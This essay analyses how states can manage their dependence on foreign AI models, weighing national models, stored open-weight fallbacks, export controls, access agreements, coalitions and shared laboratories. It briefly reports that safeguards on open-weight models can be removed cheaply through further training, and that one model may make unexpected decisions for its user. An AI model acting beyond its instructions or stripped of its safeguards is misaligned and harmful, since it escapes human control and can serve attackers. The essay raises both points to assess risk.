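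Language alone doesn't justify training a model from scratch. Researchers at McGill-NLP in Montreal further trained a version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 20 African languages. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting a model in this way costs less than $10 million. A government whose main complaint is that foreign models write poor Catalan or Yoruba can solve most of the problem for a tiny fraction of the price of a frontier model.

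The argument from values is harder to dismiss, because an adapted model keeps much of its original developer's training. Rohozinski argues that a government that uses an American model to assess its exposure to American sanctions has given up part of its statecraft. Even without deliberate propaganda, a model trained mostly on American discussions of sanctions might treat the US government's view as neutral, and officials who read only its summaries would have little reason to notice.

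That risk is plausible, but Rohozinski doesn't measure it. "National values" is also a vague specification, because citizens of one country disagree about politics and religion, and somebody has to decide whose views the national model will reflect. Suppliers also use the language of values loosely. OpenAI promised to build on "democratic AI rails" in its programme for other countries, but its first official partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies.

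### The skill to judge a model

One argument for building national models is that it develops skills, because people learn how models go wrong by making them. A team that has trained a model has had to choose data, has seen training fail and has had to discover why a change that improved one ability damaged another. A state that has only bought models has few people with this experience, so it may have to rely on the supplier to explain what a model can do and whether it is safe.

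Dependence on foreign AI can develop slowly. In *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI* (Koopman, 2026), Mike Bracken, who founded Britain's Government Digital Service, says institutions lose sovereignty "one reasonable decision at a time". Only 12 per cent of British businesses that use AI had developed the software themselves, according to official figures in the same article. Training people is not enough if they then leave. Canada hosts roughly 10 per cent of the world's top AI researchers but attracts less than 2 per cent of the venture capital, and Rohozinski calls talent without an industrial policy "an export pipeline". A serious national project would give some of these researchers a reason to stay.

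Yet Britain's own record shows that a state can judge a frontier model without having trained one, which contradicts the strongest version of the claim. Britain has no domestically owned frontier developer, but its AI Security Institute published an assessment of Kimi K3 with its American counterpart in July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced the model. The two institutes gave the model 41 tasks that involved turning known browser flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control over what code the target runs, the most serious outcome, whereas the most capable closed models averaged about twenty successes.

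Tests like these can show what a model can do, but they are less useful for explaining why it behaves as it does. Experience of training models probably helps with that, and a state can gain it by training a model much smaller than the frontier ones. Switzerland trained Apertus on its national supercomputer and designed it for outsiders to examine. Gaining expertise is therefore a good reason for a state to train a model, but a weak one for trying to match OpenAI.

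### The objection from foreign chips

A national model usually still runs on imported chips, so critics object that building one only shifts a country's dependence from foreign models to foreign chips. CNAS makes a similar objection to national data centres. Foreign involvement also goes well beyond chips. About 70 per cent of the projects in the CNAS index have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

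Supporters can argue that even if a state still depends on foreign chips, this carries different risks from depending on a foreign model. A
 supplier can shut off a model it hosts, but a chip already in a government data centre keeps working after the seller's government bans further sales. The chip also doesn't ordinarily send officials' questions to its manufacturer. A state that controlled both the model and the machines running it would be short of new chips in a dispute, but it would still have a working service while it negotiated.

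| Arrangement | What a foreign government could still do | How soon it would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign model, hosted abroad | Stop the service, or obtain data from the supplier | Days |
| National model on a foreign company's cloud | Stop the cloud service, or obtain data from the cloud company | Days |
| National model on the state's own machines, with imported chips | Block new chips, spare parts and software support | Months or years |

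The second arrangement is the one to avoid, because the state pays for training and gets little protection in return. The third offers real protection, but it weakens over time because chips fail and age, and each new model takes more of them to train. A long embargo would therefore leave the state with a working model that gradually fell behind.

Running a downloaded open-weight model on the same machines would give the same protection without the cost of training. Supporters of national models object that someone abroad would still decide whether there is a next version. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict future generations of its companies' models, and in July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on access to the Chinese models already available. Neither government could erase a copy that a state had already stored, but the state would need to be able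 to train its own models to replace that copy without anyone's permission.

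## The case for using foreign models while keeping a working fallback at home

A government can use a foreign frontier model for most of its work and also keep a weaker model that it runs itself, in case the foreign one becomes unavailable. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend this to dependent states in general. They think a state can protect its critical systems without a frontier model of its own if it has a fallback. The fallback only has to be good enough to keep those systems running.

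The United States takes a similar precaution. NSPM-11, a national security memorandum of June 2026, directs security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from multiple suppliers and to keep operational control of their own systems.

### Having a service and having a copy

Hosted access lasts only as long as the supplier provides it. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, firms that used them through the large cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty fell on the developer regardless of platform.

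A stored copy of the weights works just as well after the developer ends its service. The developer can refuse to supply new versions, repairs and advice, but it cannot access the state's disks. A government that wanted to stop all use of a published model would have to find every copy and have legal power over every holder.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe the June order as a shift from controlling things, such as the machines and blueprints covered by Cold War export controls, to controlling relationships. A state that stores model weights relies partly on something it holds, rather than entirely on its relationship with suppliers.

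The state needs a legal right to use its copy, and the terms of open-weight licences vary. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the chamber's China committee noted that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A government can also negotiate a licence to hold a closed model's weights, but the contract determines whether it may keep using them during a dispute.

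### The failed controls on encryption

The United States has tried before to keep useful software from spreading abroad. In the 1990s it classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. The best-known case involved PGP, an encryption program that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. Copies soon spread abroad. A criminal investigation of Zimmermann did not reverse this spread and ended without charges in 1996. By 2000 the United States had largely dismantled the controls. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute their failure to academic publication, open-source software and industry pressure.

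Much of the failure comes from how easily software can be copied. Customs officers can keep a machine from its buyer by seizing it, but if they delete one copy of a program or a set of published weights, every other copy still works, and anyone who has one can make more for almost nothing.

But encryption ran on ordinary computers and a good cipher can stay useful for decades, while a large AI model needs expensive chips and falls behind newer models within months. The encryption precedent is strong evidence that a government can't recall a released model, but much weaker evidence that it can't restrict the hardware or the next release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Even controls that eventually fail can do harm in the meantime. The encryption rules lasted for years,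 and a state that lost frontier AI for that long would suffer.

### What a working fallback needs

Storing Kimi K3 is easier than running it. At one byte per weight, its 2.8 trillion weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. To run the model, Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 specialised chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that price, 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million, though a small buyer might pay more. A government would also need buildings, power and spares, and several such installations to serve many officials at once.

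The machines needed to run the fallback should be installed at home before an emergency. Woodward and Rogoyski advise against relying on a copy of an open model hosted by someone else, because a government can cut off that access too.

Even local machines need outside support. France has approved or is assessing "trusted cloud" services in which French-controlled companies run Google or Microsoft technology. According to the newsletter vizierprime, the head of the French cyber security agency estimated that these services could keep working for six to twelve months without updates from their American suppliers.

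A fallback also needs people who can install, monitor and repair it. They will be better at this if some routine work runs on the fallback all year. They also have to limit what the model may do, a job that a hosted supplier would otherwise share. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, so an agency that lets it act on government systems has to restrict its permissions and log its actions.

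The ministry's applications must also work with more than one model. Over time, staff tune their instructions to suit one model, and programmers build on one supplier's formats and login system. European Union law gives cloud customers a right to switch providers and bans switching charges from January 2027, but that right is of little use to a ministry whose software works with only one supplier.

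Finally, officials have to practise switching to the fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular tests for security-critical work. A useful test would block the foreign model for a day and see which services stop, including any that nobody knew depended on it. It should also compare the two models' answers, since they can rank the same risks differently. If the fallback flags twice as many tax returns as suspicious, the tax office needs to find that out before an emergency.

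### The portfolio and its price

Woodward and Rogoyski set out four things that a state without frontier capability can afford:

| What the state buys | What it involves | Indicative cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic inference | Computers under national control that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier withdraws its model |
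| Control of data and rules | National authority over training and operational data, and legal power to audit systems in use | Modest, mostly legal and institutional | Foreigners can see sensitive data |
| Adapted national models | Further training of open-weight models for national languages and priority fields | Under $10 million per model | The market neglects local needs |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent testing, and training for people who operate and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The state cannot judge or make use of what it buys |

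These are rough orders of magnitude, and Woodward and Rogoyski don't give a period for the cost of domestic inference. Chips need replacing, so a finance ministry should expect to pay much of that cost again every few years. Even so, the portfolio costs far less than the billions that a frontier training programme requires.

They also advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. In practice, that means one American and one Chinese supplier. Many American allies would refuse to send sensitive work to a Chinese service, so they would have to rely more on the fallback.

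Britain is buying much of this portfolio. Its public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold in the year after January 2025, and a group of British firms is building an open-weight national model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

### Which work can run on the second-best model

A state has to work out which functions a weaker model could handle before it can decide how large a fallback to buy. Woodward and Rogoyski do some of this for cyber defence. A weaker model can sort system logs, help write rules for detecting intrusions, rank software patches by urgency and review code. They call such a capability "a floor, not parity" because it may not keep up with attackers who have a better model.

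The same distinction applies elsewhere in government. Some tasks have a fairly fixed standard, so a model that translates regulations accurately today will still do so in three years, whatever other models appear. Other tasks are contests, such as finding flaws in government software before a hostile intelligence service does, and how good a model must be for these depends on the opponent's model.

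A ministry can test this directly. It could take a few hundred past cases with known outcomes, run them through both models and have officials grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It would also need to ask how long each function could stop before serious harm followed. Together these two questions give a rough plan:

| | Work that can wait | Work that cannot wait |
|---|---|---|
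| **Fixed standard** | Translating archives: reserve no capacity | Sorting security logs: reserve capacity on the fallback and practise the switch |
| **Contest with an opponent** | Preparing next year's trade talks: wait, or use another foreign supplier | Finding unknown software flaws during an attack: use the fallback as a minimum, with skilled staff and a second frontier supplier |

The state will need to revise the plan as open models become able to do more of the work and improving attackers raise the standard in contests. In urgent contests, a fallback limits the damage but does not replace the frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore conclude that the remaining risk for a state with Britain's resources is mainly diplomatic.

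### Chinese weights and removable safeguards

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so a state that wants protection from the United States may end up depending on China. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee call open-weight releases a deliberate Chinese strategy to expand global dependence. They warn that a model carries its developers' priorities and assumptions. Singapore has already accepted some of this risk, since its flagship regional model is adapted from a Chinese one.

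Supporters of a fallback reply that who made a model matters less than who operates it. The Little Tech Association, an American lobby group for start-ups, made a similar distinction in a letter to the US government in July 2026. It accepted that government and critical infrastructure might need stricter security rules for models that a foreign adversary's companies develop, control or operate remotely. But it opposed such rules for published weights that a domestic organisation hosts, unless foreign control, remote access or data exposure continued.

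This is a good answer to the fear that Beijing will monitor the service or switch it off. It doesn't address hidden faults or political slant in the weights, which remain wherever the model runs. A state that finds those risks unacceptable can use a model from elsewhere, though probably a weaker one. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October the American company Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model for coding and agent work with 501 billion weights.

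Published weights are also available to criminals, who can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. The House committees estimated that doing this to a recent Zhipu model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. An American developer had judged that model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building cyber attacks. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall such a model once its developer has released it. Open weights are useful as a fallback for the same reason.

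Attackers can already get a published model, so the risk that they will misuse it is a poor reason for a state not to keep a copy. That risk is a better reason for governments to stop companies from publishing future models, but states' fallbacks would then become increasingly outdated.

### Whether China will keep releasing models

Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in the summer of 2026 about limiting overseas access to China's top AI models. The talks covered both closed and more open models, though the limits might apply only to future models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but excludes access through an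 API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

China's draft rules supervise the transfer of the technology, which a state needs for a fallback. Unlike the American order of June, they do not restrict hosted services. So far the supervision has allowed releases to continue. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a state-media report of 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 at about the same time.

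Pressure from the United States could also weaken future Chinese releases. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes how Washington and American developers are restricting methods that Chinese companies have long relied on, including distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the usable reasoning that others can extract from its models by 90 to 99 per cent.

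If releases did stop, replacing the stored copies would become cheaper over time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A state could therefore eventually train a model as good as the one in storage, though frontier models would have improved by then.

### Washington and the July letters

The United States might itself restrict Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026 some officials suggested export controls and other limits in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models, according to Tech Policy Press. Two open letters opposed the idea. In one, on 22 July, the Little Tech Association asked Washington on behalf of 179 founders and member companies to preserve American developers' access to open models from around the world.

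Two days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They conceded that modified versions of released models are "difficult to trace or reverse". Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, can sell chips to anyone who wants to run one.

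Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing the opposite case in Washington that week. OpenAI was friendlier in public. Its co-founder Greg Brockman told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026). The letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. OpenAI, Google and Amazon have signed, but Anthropic has not.

Zhou found that, by mid-October, the US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models in general or put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. Congress was considering narrower measures. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would ban models associated with ten named Chinese companies from the Defense Department,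 along with models substantially derived from theirs. If that section became law, a foreign defence contractor might have to keep its own government's Qwen-based fallback out of anything it sold to the department.

These measures would not stop a foreign ministry from running a Chinese model, but broader American restrictions could make one harder to obtain. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the same government might then have power over both a dependent state's hosted service and its fallback. They advise states to store the weights, and the means to run them, while both are available. The hardware matters as much as the weights under the November chip rule, which CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) also covers. A Malaysian company can download GLM-5.3 for its government, but it now needs an American licence to import the advanced chips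 to run it.

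## The case for sharing control through agreements and joint ownership

A state with a good fallback can survive losing access to a foreign model, but the fallback gives it no say in whether that happens. Some governments and researchers think states can negotiate a say. Sharing a frontier model would still save money if decisions were not all left to one company and one government. States already share other expensive systems under agreements that settle who pays, who votes and who can leave.

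Tanner and colleagues call the general approach "managed interdependence". A government works out what it depends on at each layer of the technology, spreads its purchases among several suppliers and partners, and uses contracts and technical standards so that it can move its work elsewhere. It relies on alliances to reduce the risks it can't remove alone. How much this achieves depends on what the partners will give up, which could range from a promise to keep a service running to part-ownership of the model.

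### Access in exchange for security commitments

Assured access is a negotiated promise that a foreign model will stay available on stated terms. Stanford FSI discusses it in a memo drawing on a workshop held by Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 17 June 2026. The United States would offer access to frontier models in return for safety and security commitments from the other country. Even a country that can do most of its work with open models might want assured access for the few tasks that need the most capable models available.

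The memo doesn't draft the terms, but we can roughly infer them. The buyer might promise to guard its data centres against theft, keep the model away from sanctioned firms and report serious incidents. The American government would promise not to interrupt the service except on listed grounds and after notice. A promise from the developer alone would not be enough, because the developer has to obey American law even when it conflicts with its contracts.

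The parties would also need to define access. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, points out that access is a matter of degree. Suppliers already give customers different speeds and usage limits. Schemes that screen who can use risky capabilities, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, will let them distinguish more finely between customers. Under a vague agreement, a foreign ministry could end up with slow access to last year's model and no grounds for complaint. A useful agreement would specify the class of model, the volume of use and the response time.

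The hardest part of these agreements is enforcing them. Probably no court could order Washington to restore a service it had stopped on security grounds. A president's promise may not outlast the presidency. An act of Congress would be harder to reverse, but a later Congress could repeal it. Stanford FSI reports that many countries do not currently see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and it concludes that without trust, assurances matter less than what each side could do to the other.

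A stronger guarantee would be a sealed copy of the weights, kept in the buyer's country, which the buyer could open if the service stopped. But American officials and developers would worry about theft, and the copy would become outdated, like any other fallback.

The two sides may also disagree about the purpose of the agreement. American proposals tend to call for commitments on catastrophic risks, but many developing countries are more worried about informal workers losing their jobs and about AI reducing the value of their labour in global supply chains. They might still accept security conditions in exchange for access, much as the United Arab Emirates did to obtain chips, but governments that see no benefit in a safety rule have little reason to enforce it well.

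### The Japanese banks and Mythos

Japan is an example of how access can work without such an agreement. In May 2026 Anthropic was letting only selected organisations, mostly American, use its Mythos model, because the model was good at finding weaknesses in software. Japan's three largest banks wanted to use it to defend their own systems. On 12 May their officials met Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, who was visiting Japan, and the American side signalled that it would consider the request favourably, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*.

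The next day, *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (Yamaguchi, Uranaka and Nussey, 2026) cited a person with direct knowledge who expected the banks to get the model by about the end of the month. Reuters' *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026) cited a Nikkei report that Bessent had probably told the banks himself, and that they would be the first Japanese companies to have it. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, then confirmed on the record, in Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*, that Bessent had told her on 12 May of plans to give the Japanese government and Japanese companies access within two weeks.

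A member of the American cabinet announced, while visiting Japan, an ally, who would get a private company's product. *Against Comparative Advantage* takes this as evidence that Washington already uses access as a tool of foreign policy. That reading is reasonable, but the news reports don't mention Japan giving anything in return, and Anthropic was already planning to extend access to European and British banks for its own reasons.

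Either way, Japan received a favour, with a start date but no commitment about how long it would last. The following month the same American government restricted Anthropic's Mythos models but exempted some trusted partners. An ally may benefit from such an arrangement for years, but only while it stays in good standing.

### Leverage that may work only once

If mutual leverage matters more than promises, a state needs something the Americans want. Stanford FSI lists scarce inputs such as critical minerals or cheap energy, a market too large for suppliers to lose, and valuable local data. It gives India's data and Brazil's energy as examples. It also warns that a country may be able to use such leverage, or even threaten to, only once.

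Suppose a country supplies most of a mineral that chipmakers need and threatens to stop exports unless Washington restores its access to a model. The threat may work at first, because the chipmakers have no other source. They then build up stocks, sign contracts with mines elsewhere and redesign what they can. If the country stopped exports three years later, it would mainly hurt its own miners. The June order similarly gave America's customers a reason to look for alternatives.

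This suggests that a state would do better to trade its leverage early for lasting terms, such as a local copy of the weights or a long notice period, than to save it for an emergency and use it to get one service back.

*Against Comparative Advantage* is more pessimistic. It argues that middle powers (countries with substantial economies but no frontier developer) "cannot compel access to frontier AI built in the US". Few of them could win a contest that began with restricting a chokepoint, because they would have to endure the American response. That response could be vertical, with harsher measures in the same dispute, or horizontal, with pressure in unrelated areas such as trade or defence. The Netherlands, for example, could in principle withhold ASML's chipmaking machines, but those machines contain American parts, and the Dutch also rely on the United States for much of their security.

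The objection is convincing about compulsion but less so about bargaining, because a state can get better terms without being able to win an all-out dispute. It only has to ensure that a cut-off would hurt Washington more than it would help. That might be enough to deter an official weighing a minor restriction, but probably not a White House that thinks national security is at stake. Assured access is therefore likely to be least reliable in a serious crisis, when the customer needs it most.

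The essay also argues that countries can increase their leverage. It recommends state-backed laboratories that build open models behind the frontier, partly because a better alternative at home improves a country's negotiating position. Its main precedent is South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea to concentrate on machinery because it had no comparative advantage in steel, but by 1981 the Bank was describing the country's steelmaker, POSCO, as the most efficient in the world. The example shows that a country can create an advantage it didn't start with, but not how often such attempts succeed. An AI model, unlike a steel mill, can also become obsolete within a year or two.

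Countries with neither minerals nor a large market have much less to offer. Stanford FSI notes that philanthropic organisations have started to broker agreements between American developers and poorer countries for particular uses. These agreements may help a health service or a school system, but they depend on goodwill, and it is unclear whether they can grow into anything larger.

### Buying together and the "third stack"

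States with little leverage individually might have more if they agreed on common standards for buying and using AI and negotiated as one large customer. A supplier that refused their terms would lose business from all of them. The group might demand notice before a supplier withdraws a model, a right to test each new version, or software that works with several suppliers' models.

The same coalition could go further and use its combined spending to support a "third stack", built from open-source models and various makers' chips, as an alternative to the American and Chinese systems. Members would promise one another to buy from the shared system, and each would have to enforce that promise through its own procurement rules. Stanford FSI sees this logic in the European Union's efforts on regulation and technological sovereignty. The EU has an advantage over a looser coalition because its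 courts can hold members to common rules.

Between them, the middle powers appear to have most of what frontier AI requires. Tanner and colleagues rank countries by their strength in ten layers of AI, from physical inputs to skilled people and institutions. EU members lead in every layer except computing hardware, where Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are all strong. But the ranking for models draws on how many large systems a country has produced, and a country can produce many without producing a frontier model. A country that leads in hardware also may not be able to make finished AI chips.

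The larger difficulty is getting states to join and stay. Take a third stack that costs $10 billion a year, however many states use it, and is worth $1.3 billion a year to each of ten members. Each pays $1 billion and comes out $0.3 billion ahead. Now consider what happens if some of them leave:

| Members remaining | Cost to each | Gain or loss to each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.00 billion | gain of $0.30 billion |
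| 8 | $1.25 billion | gain of $0.05 billion |
| 7 | $1.43 billion | loss of $0.13 billion |
| 5 | $2.00 billion | loss of $0.70 billion |

The numbers in this example are invented, but the pattern is general. If n members split a fixed cost F equally and the stack is worth v to each, staying makes sense only while F/n is less than v. Here the coalition survives two departures and collapses after the third, even though the ten states were collectively better off with it.

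States have two good reasons to leave. If the models are open, a country that pays nothing can download them and gain the full $1.3 billion. The United States could also make individual members a better offer. Stanford FSI thinks Washington might see an independent stack as a challenge to its national security and pursue separate deals to prevent one from emerging. The United States would need to win over only three of the ten members.

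A coalition could respond by collecting several years of funding in advance or by keeping the best versions of its models for members. Both would help, but advance funding would give members less freedom to leave, and keeping the best versions for members would give outsiders less reason to build on the models. A buyers' club that only negotiates better terms with existing suppliers is easier to hold together, since it has no laboratory to fund and a departure doesn't leave the other members with a bigger bill.

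Poorer countries are interested in a more modest kind of pooling. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies provide a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A regional pool could run fallback models for countries that can't afford their own machines. Its members would have to agree in advance on who gets priority if they all lose a hosted model at once. They would also depend on whichever country houses the machines.

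### A laboratory that several states own

Joint ownership goes furthest in sharing control, because the members would decide what the model is for as well as whether they can use it. In November 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which calls on mid-sized economies to cooperate on competitive frontier models. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), the blueprint warns that countries without their own models, or the hardware to train them, will have to choose "between dependence and weakness". Two of the forum's staff co-signed the blueprint.

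People who favour a joint project often point to CERN, Airbus or Intelsat as a model. These organisations shared control in very different ways.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory founded in 1954, charges its members roughly in proportion to their national income but gives each one vote on its governing council. A small state would have real influence in an AI laboratory run the same way. However, CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results public. States that want a shared model for intelligence or defence would have to drop both rules and cooperate on work much more sensitive than physics.

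Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership between French and German manufacturers, and Spanish and British firms joined later. Each partner made part of the aircraft, so none could finish one without the others, which gave them all a reason to keep cooperating. Model weights are harder to divide. If each partner stored only a portion, any one of them could stop the service for all the rest. If each had a complete copy, no partner could cut off another, but none could prevent another from misusing the model, and the weights could be stolen from several places.

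Intelsat, which ran communications satellites, is the only one of the three that included the leading power from the start. When it began in 1964, members had votes in proportion to their investment. The American company Comsat had about 61 per cent of both and also managed the system. Major decisions needed more votes than Comsat had, so the United States could block them but could not pass them alone. The American share fell as other countries joined and used the satellites more.

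None of these organisations had to look after anything like a frontier model, so the last two columns of the table below are inferences about how an AI laboratory built on each pattern would probably work.

| Pattern | Votes | Custody of the weights | Rights of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | One per member state | One site under the organisation's control | Broad, since members' own scientists would work there |
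| Airbus | Shares that the partners negotiate | Divided among the partners, or a copy for each | Easy for a partner's own part, by agreement for the rest |
| Intelsat | In proportion to investment and use | With the leading member's operator | Whatever the founding agreement obliges the operator to show |

Who joins a shared laboratory matters more than which pattern it follows. A laboratory that included the United States might have a frontier model, but the United States would contribute most of the value and expect most of the votes. It also has little reason to share control of something it already has. A laboratory without the United States could give each member a proper say, but its model would be weaker and would probably run on American-designed chips.

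A state may gain more from holding its own complete copy of a model than from having a vote on how it is shared. It can be outvoted on whether access is withdrawn, and the country hosting the laboratory could ignore the result and seize the machines. A treaty can make the premises legally off limits to the host's officials, as CERN's agreement with Switzerland does, but this works only if the host respects it. A state with its own copy would still have the model after a seizure. Inspection rights would also help, because part-owners could examine the weights and training data, which customers of a hosted service normally can't.

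*Against Comparative Advantage* recommends starting with national laboratories because countries would find it hard to coordinate and to agree how to share the benefits. Informal agreements would link the laboratories, which could merge later. Companies have already begun to consolidate across borders, as when Canada's Cohere acquired Germany's Aleph Alpha. Countries could begin training models without years of treaty negotiations first. However, by the time a merger is due, each country will have staff, sites and suppliers that it wants to protect, and several countries will have paid to train similar models.

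### What governments have agreed so far

The agreements governments have reached are about safety. The most substantial is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. By 23 November, Macron was counting 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

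The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to sharing information about serious incidents. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would help a dependent state that can't afford a testing institute. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a condition that leaves them much room to refuse. The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties.

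It also doesn't assure access. No signatory promises to keep serving anyone, although the opening sentence refers to AI that is "widely available to all". The developers do promise to build mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, which is sensible for safety but doesn't reassure a customer worried about losing its service.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The two producer states, whose governments could order a withdrawal, have therefore made no commitments under it. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles to sell in a country's market. If the signatory governments imposed that condition together, they would be using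 the purchasing power that supporters of a third stack have in mind, but so far the condition is only a proposal.

Two weeks after Paris, the UN and Barbados held the summit at which participants proposed the regional chip pools. There, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. The plan also includes support for countries that couldn't otherwise apply the rules. The next day he told the Security Council that the companies that build these systems must be accountable, as companies in aviation and medicine are, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

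The UN can at least bring in states that other forums leave out. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in a discussion of AI. Some of them want a different kind of control from the one that worries Europe. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants buyers to get a "kill switch" as a condition of sale, which would let her government shut out a foreign company's models in an emergency. This would protect Barbados from a harmful model but wouldn't help if a model it relied on became unavailable.

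Common tests might eventually make withdrawals of models less arbitrary. If governments agreed in advance which test results made a model too dangerous to offer, a supplier's government would find it harder to cut off foreign customers on its own judgement, and customers would have some warning. The United States and China would both have to accept the tests, and each has a veto in the Security Council. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade them.

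## The trade-off written as a calculation

Relying on foreign models, building a national one, keeping a fallback and sharing control all reduce some risks but have drawbacks, so a government choosing between them has to compare how large the risks and drawbacks are. Few researchers have written that comparison down. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents its qualitative account of competition between states as the first model of its kind. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) uses equations. Singh and Sengupta work for the consulting firm Accenture, though the paper gives their personal views.

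### How open a country should be

Singh and Sengupta imagine a planner who decides how to spend a country's AI budget and how open the country should be to foreign technology. The budget goes to data, computing power, AI models and "norms", which means fitting AI to local languages, values and cultural priorities. Each has a score between 0 and 1 that rises more slowly as spending grows. The score for data, for example, is 1 − e^(−ax), where x is the spending on data and a measures how much the country gets for its money. If ax is 1, the score is 0.63, and doubling the spending raises it only to 0.86.

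The score for AI models gets a bonus equal to the data score times the computing score times a constant, because a country needs both data and computing to control a model. If either score is close to zero, so is the bonus. The sovereignty index, S, is a weighted average of the four scores.

Openness, O, runs from 0 for a country that cuts itself off to 1 for one that is fully connected. It covers joint research, open models and foreign cloud services alike. Its benefit is g ln(1 + kO), where g and k set how large the benefit is and how soon it arrives. The logarithm makes the first steps towards openness the most valuable. Its cost is pO, which rises steadily as the country becomes more exposed to foreign pressure. The planner chooses the spending and the openness that make this total as large as possible:

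W = αS + (1 − α) g ln(1 + kO) − λpO

Here α is the weight on sovereignty compared with the benefits of openness, and λ is how much the country minds being exposed. Since S does not contain O, only the last two terms matter for choosing openness. A small increase in O adds benefit at the rate (1 − α)gk/(1 + kO) and cost at the rate λp. The planner should keep opening up until the two rates are equal, which happens at

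O* = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k

If the formula gives a number above 1, the best choice is 1, and if it gives a number below 0, the best choice is 0. Suppose α is 0.5, g is 1 and k is 4. These values are invented, but they show how strongly the answer depends on the cost of exposure:

| Exposure cost, λp | Best openness, O* |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 |
| 1.2 | about 0.17 |
| 2.0 | 0 |

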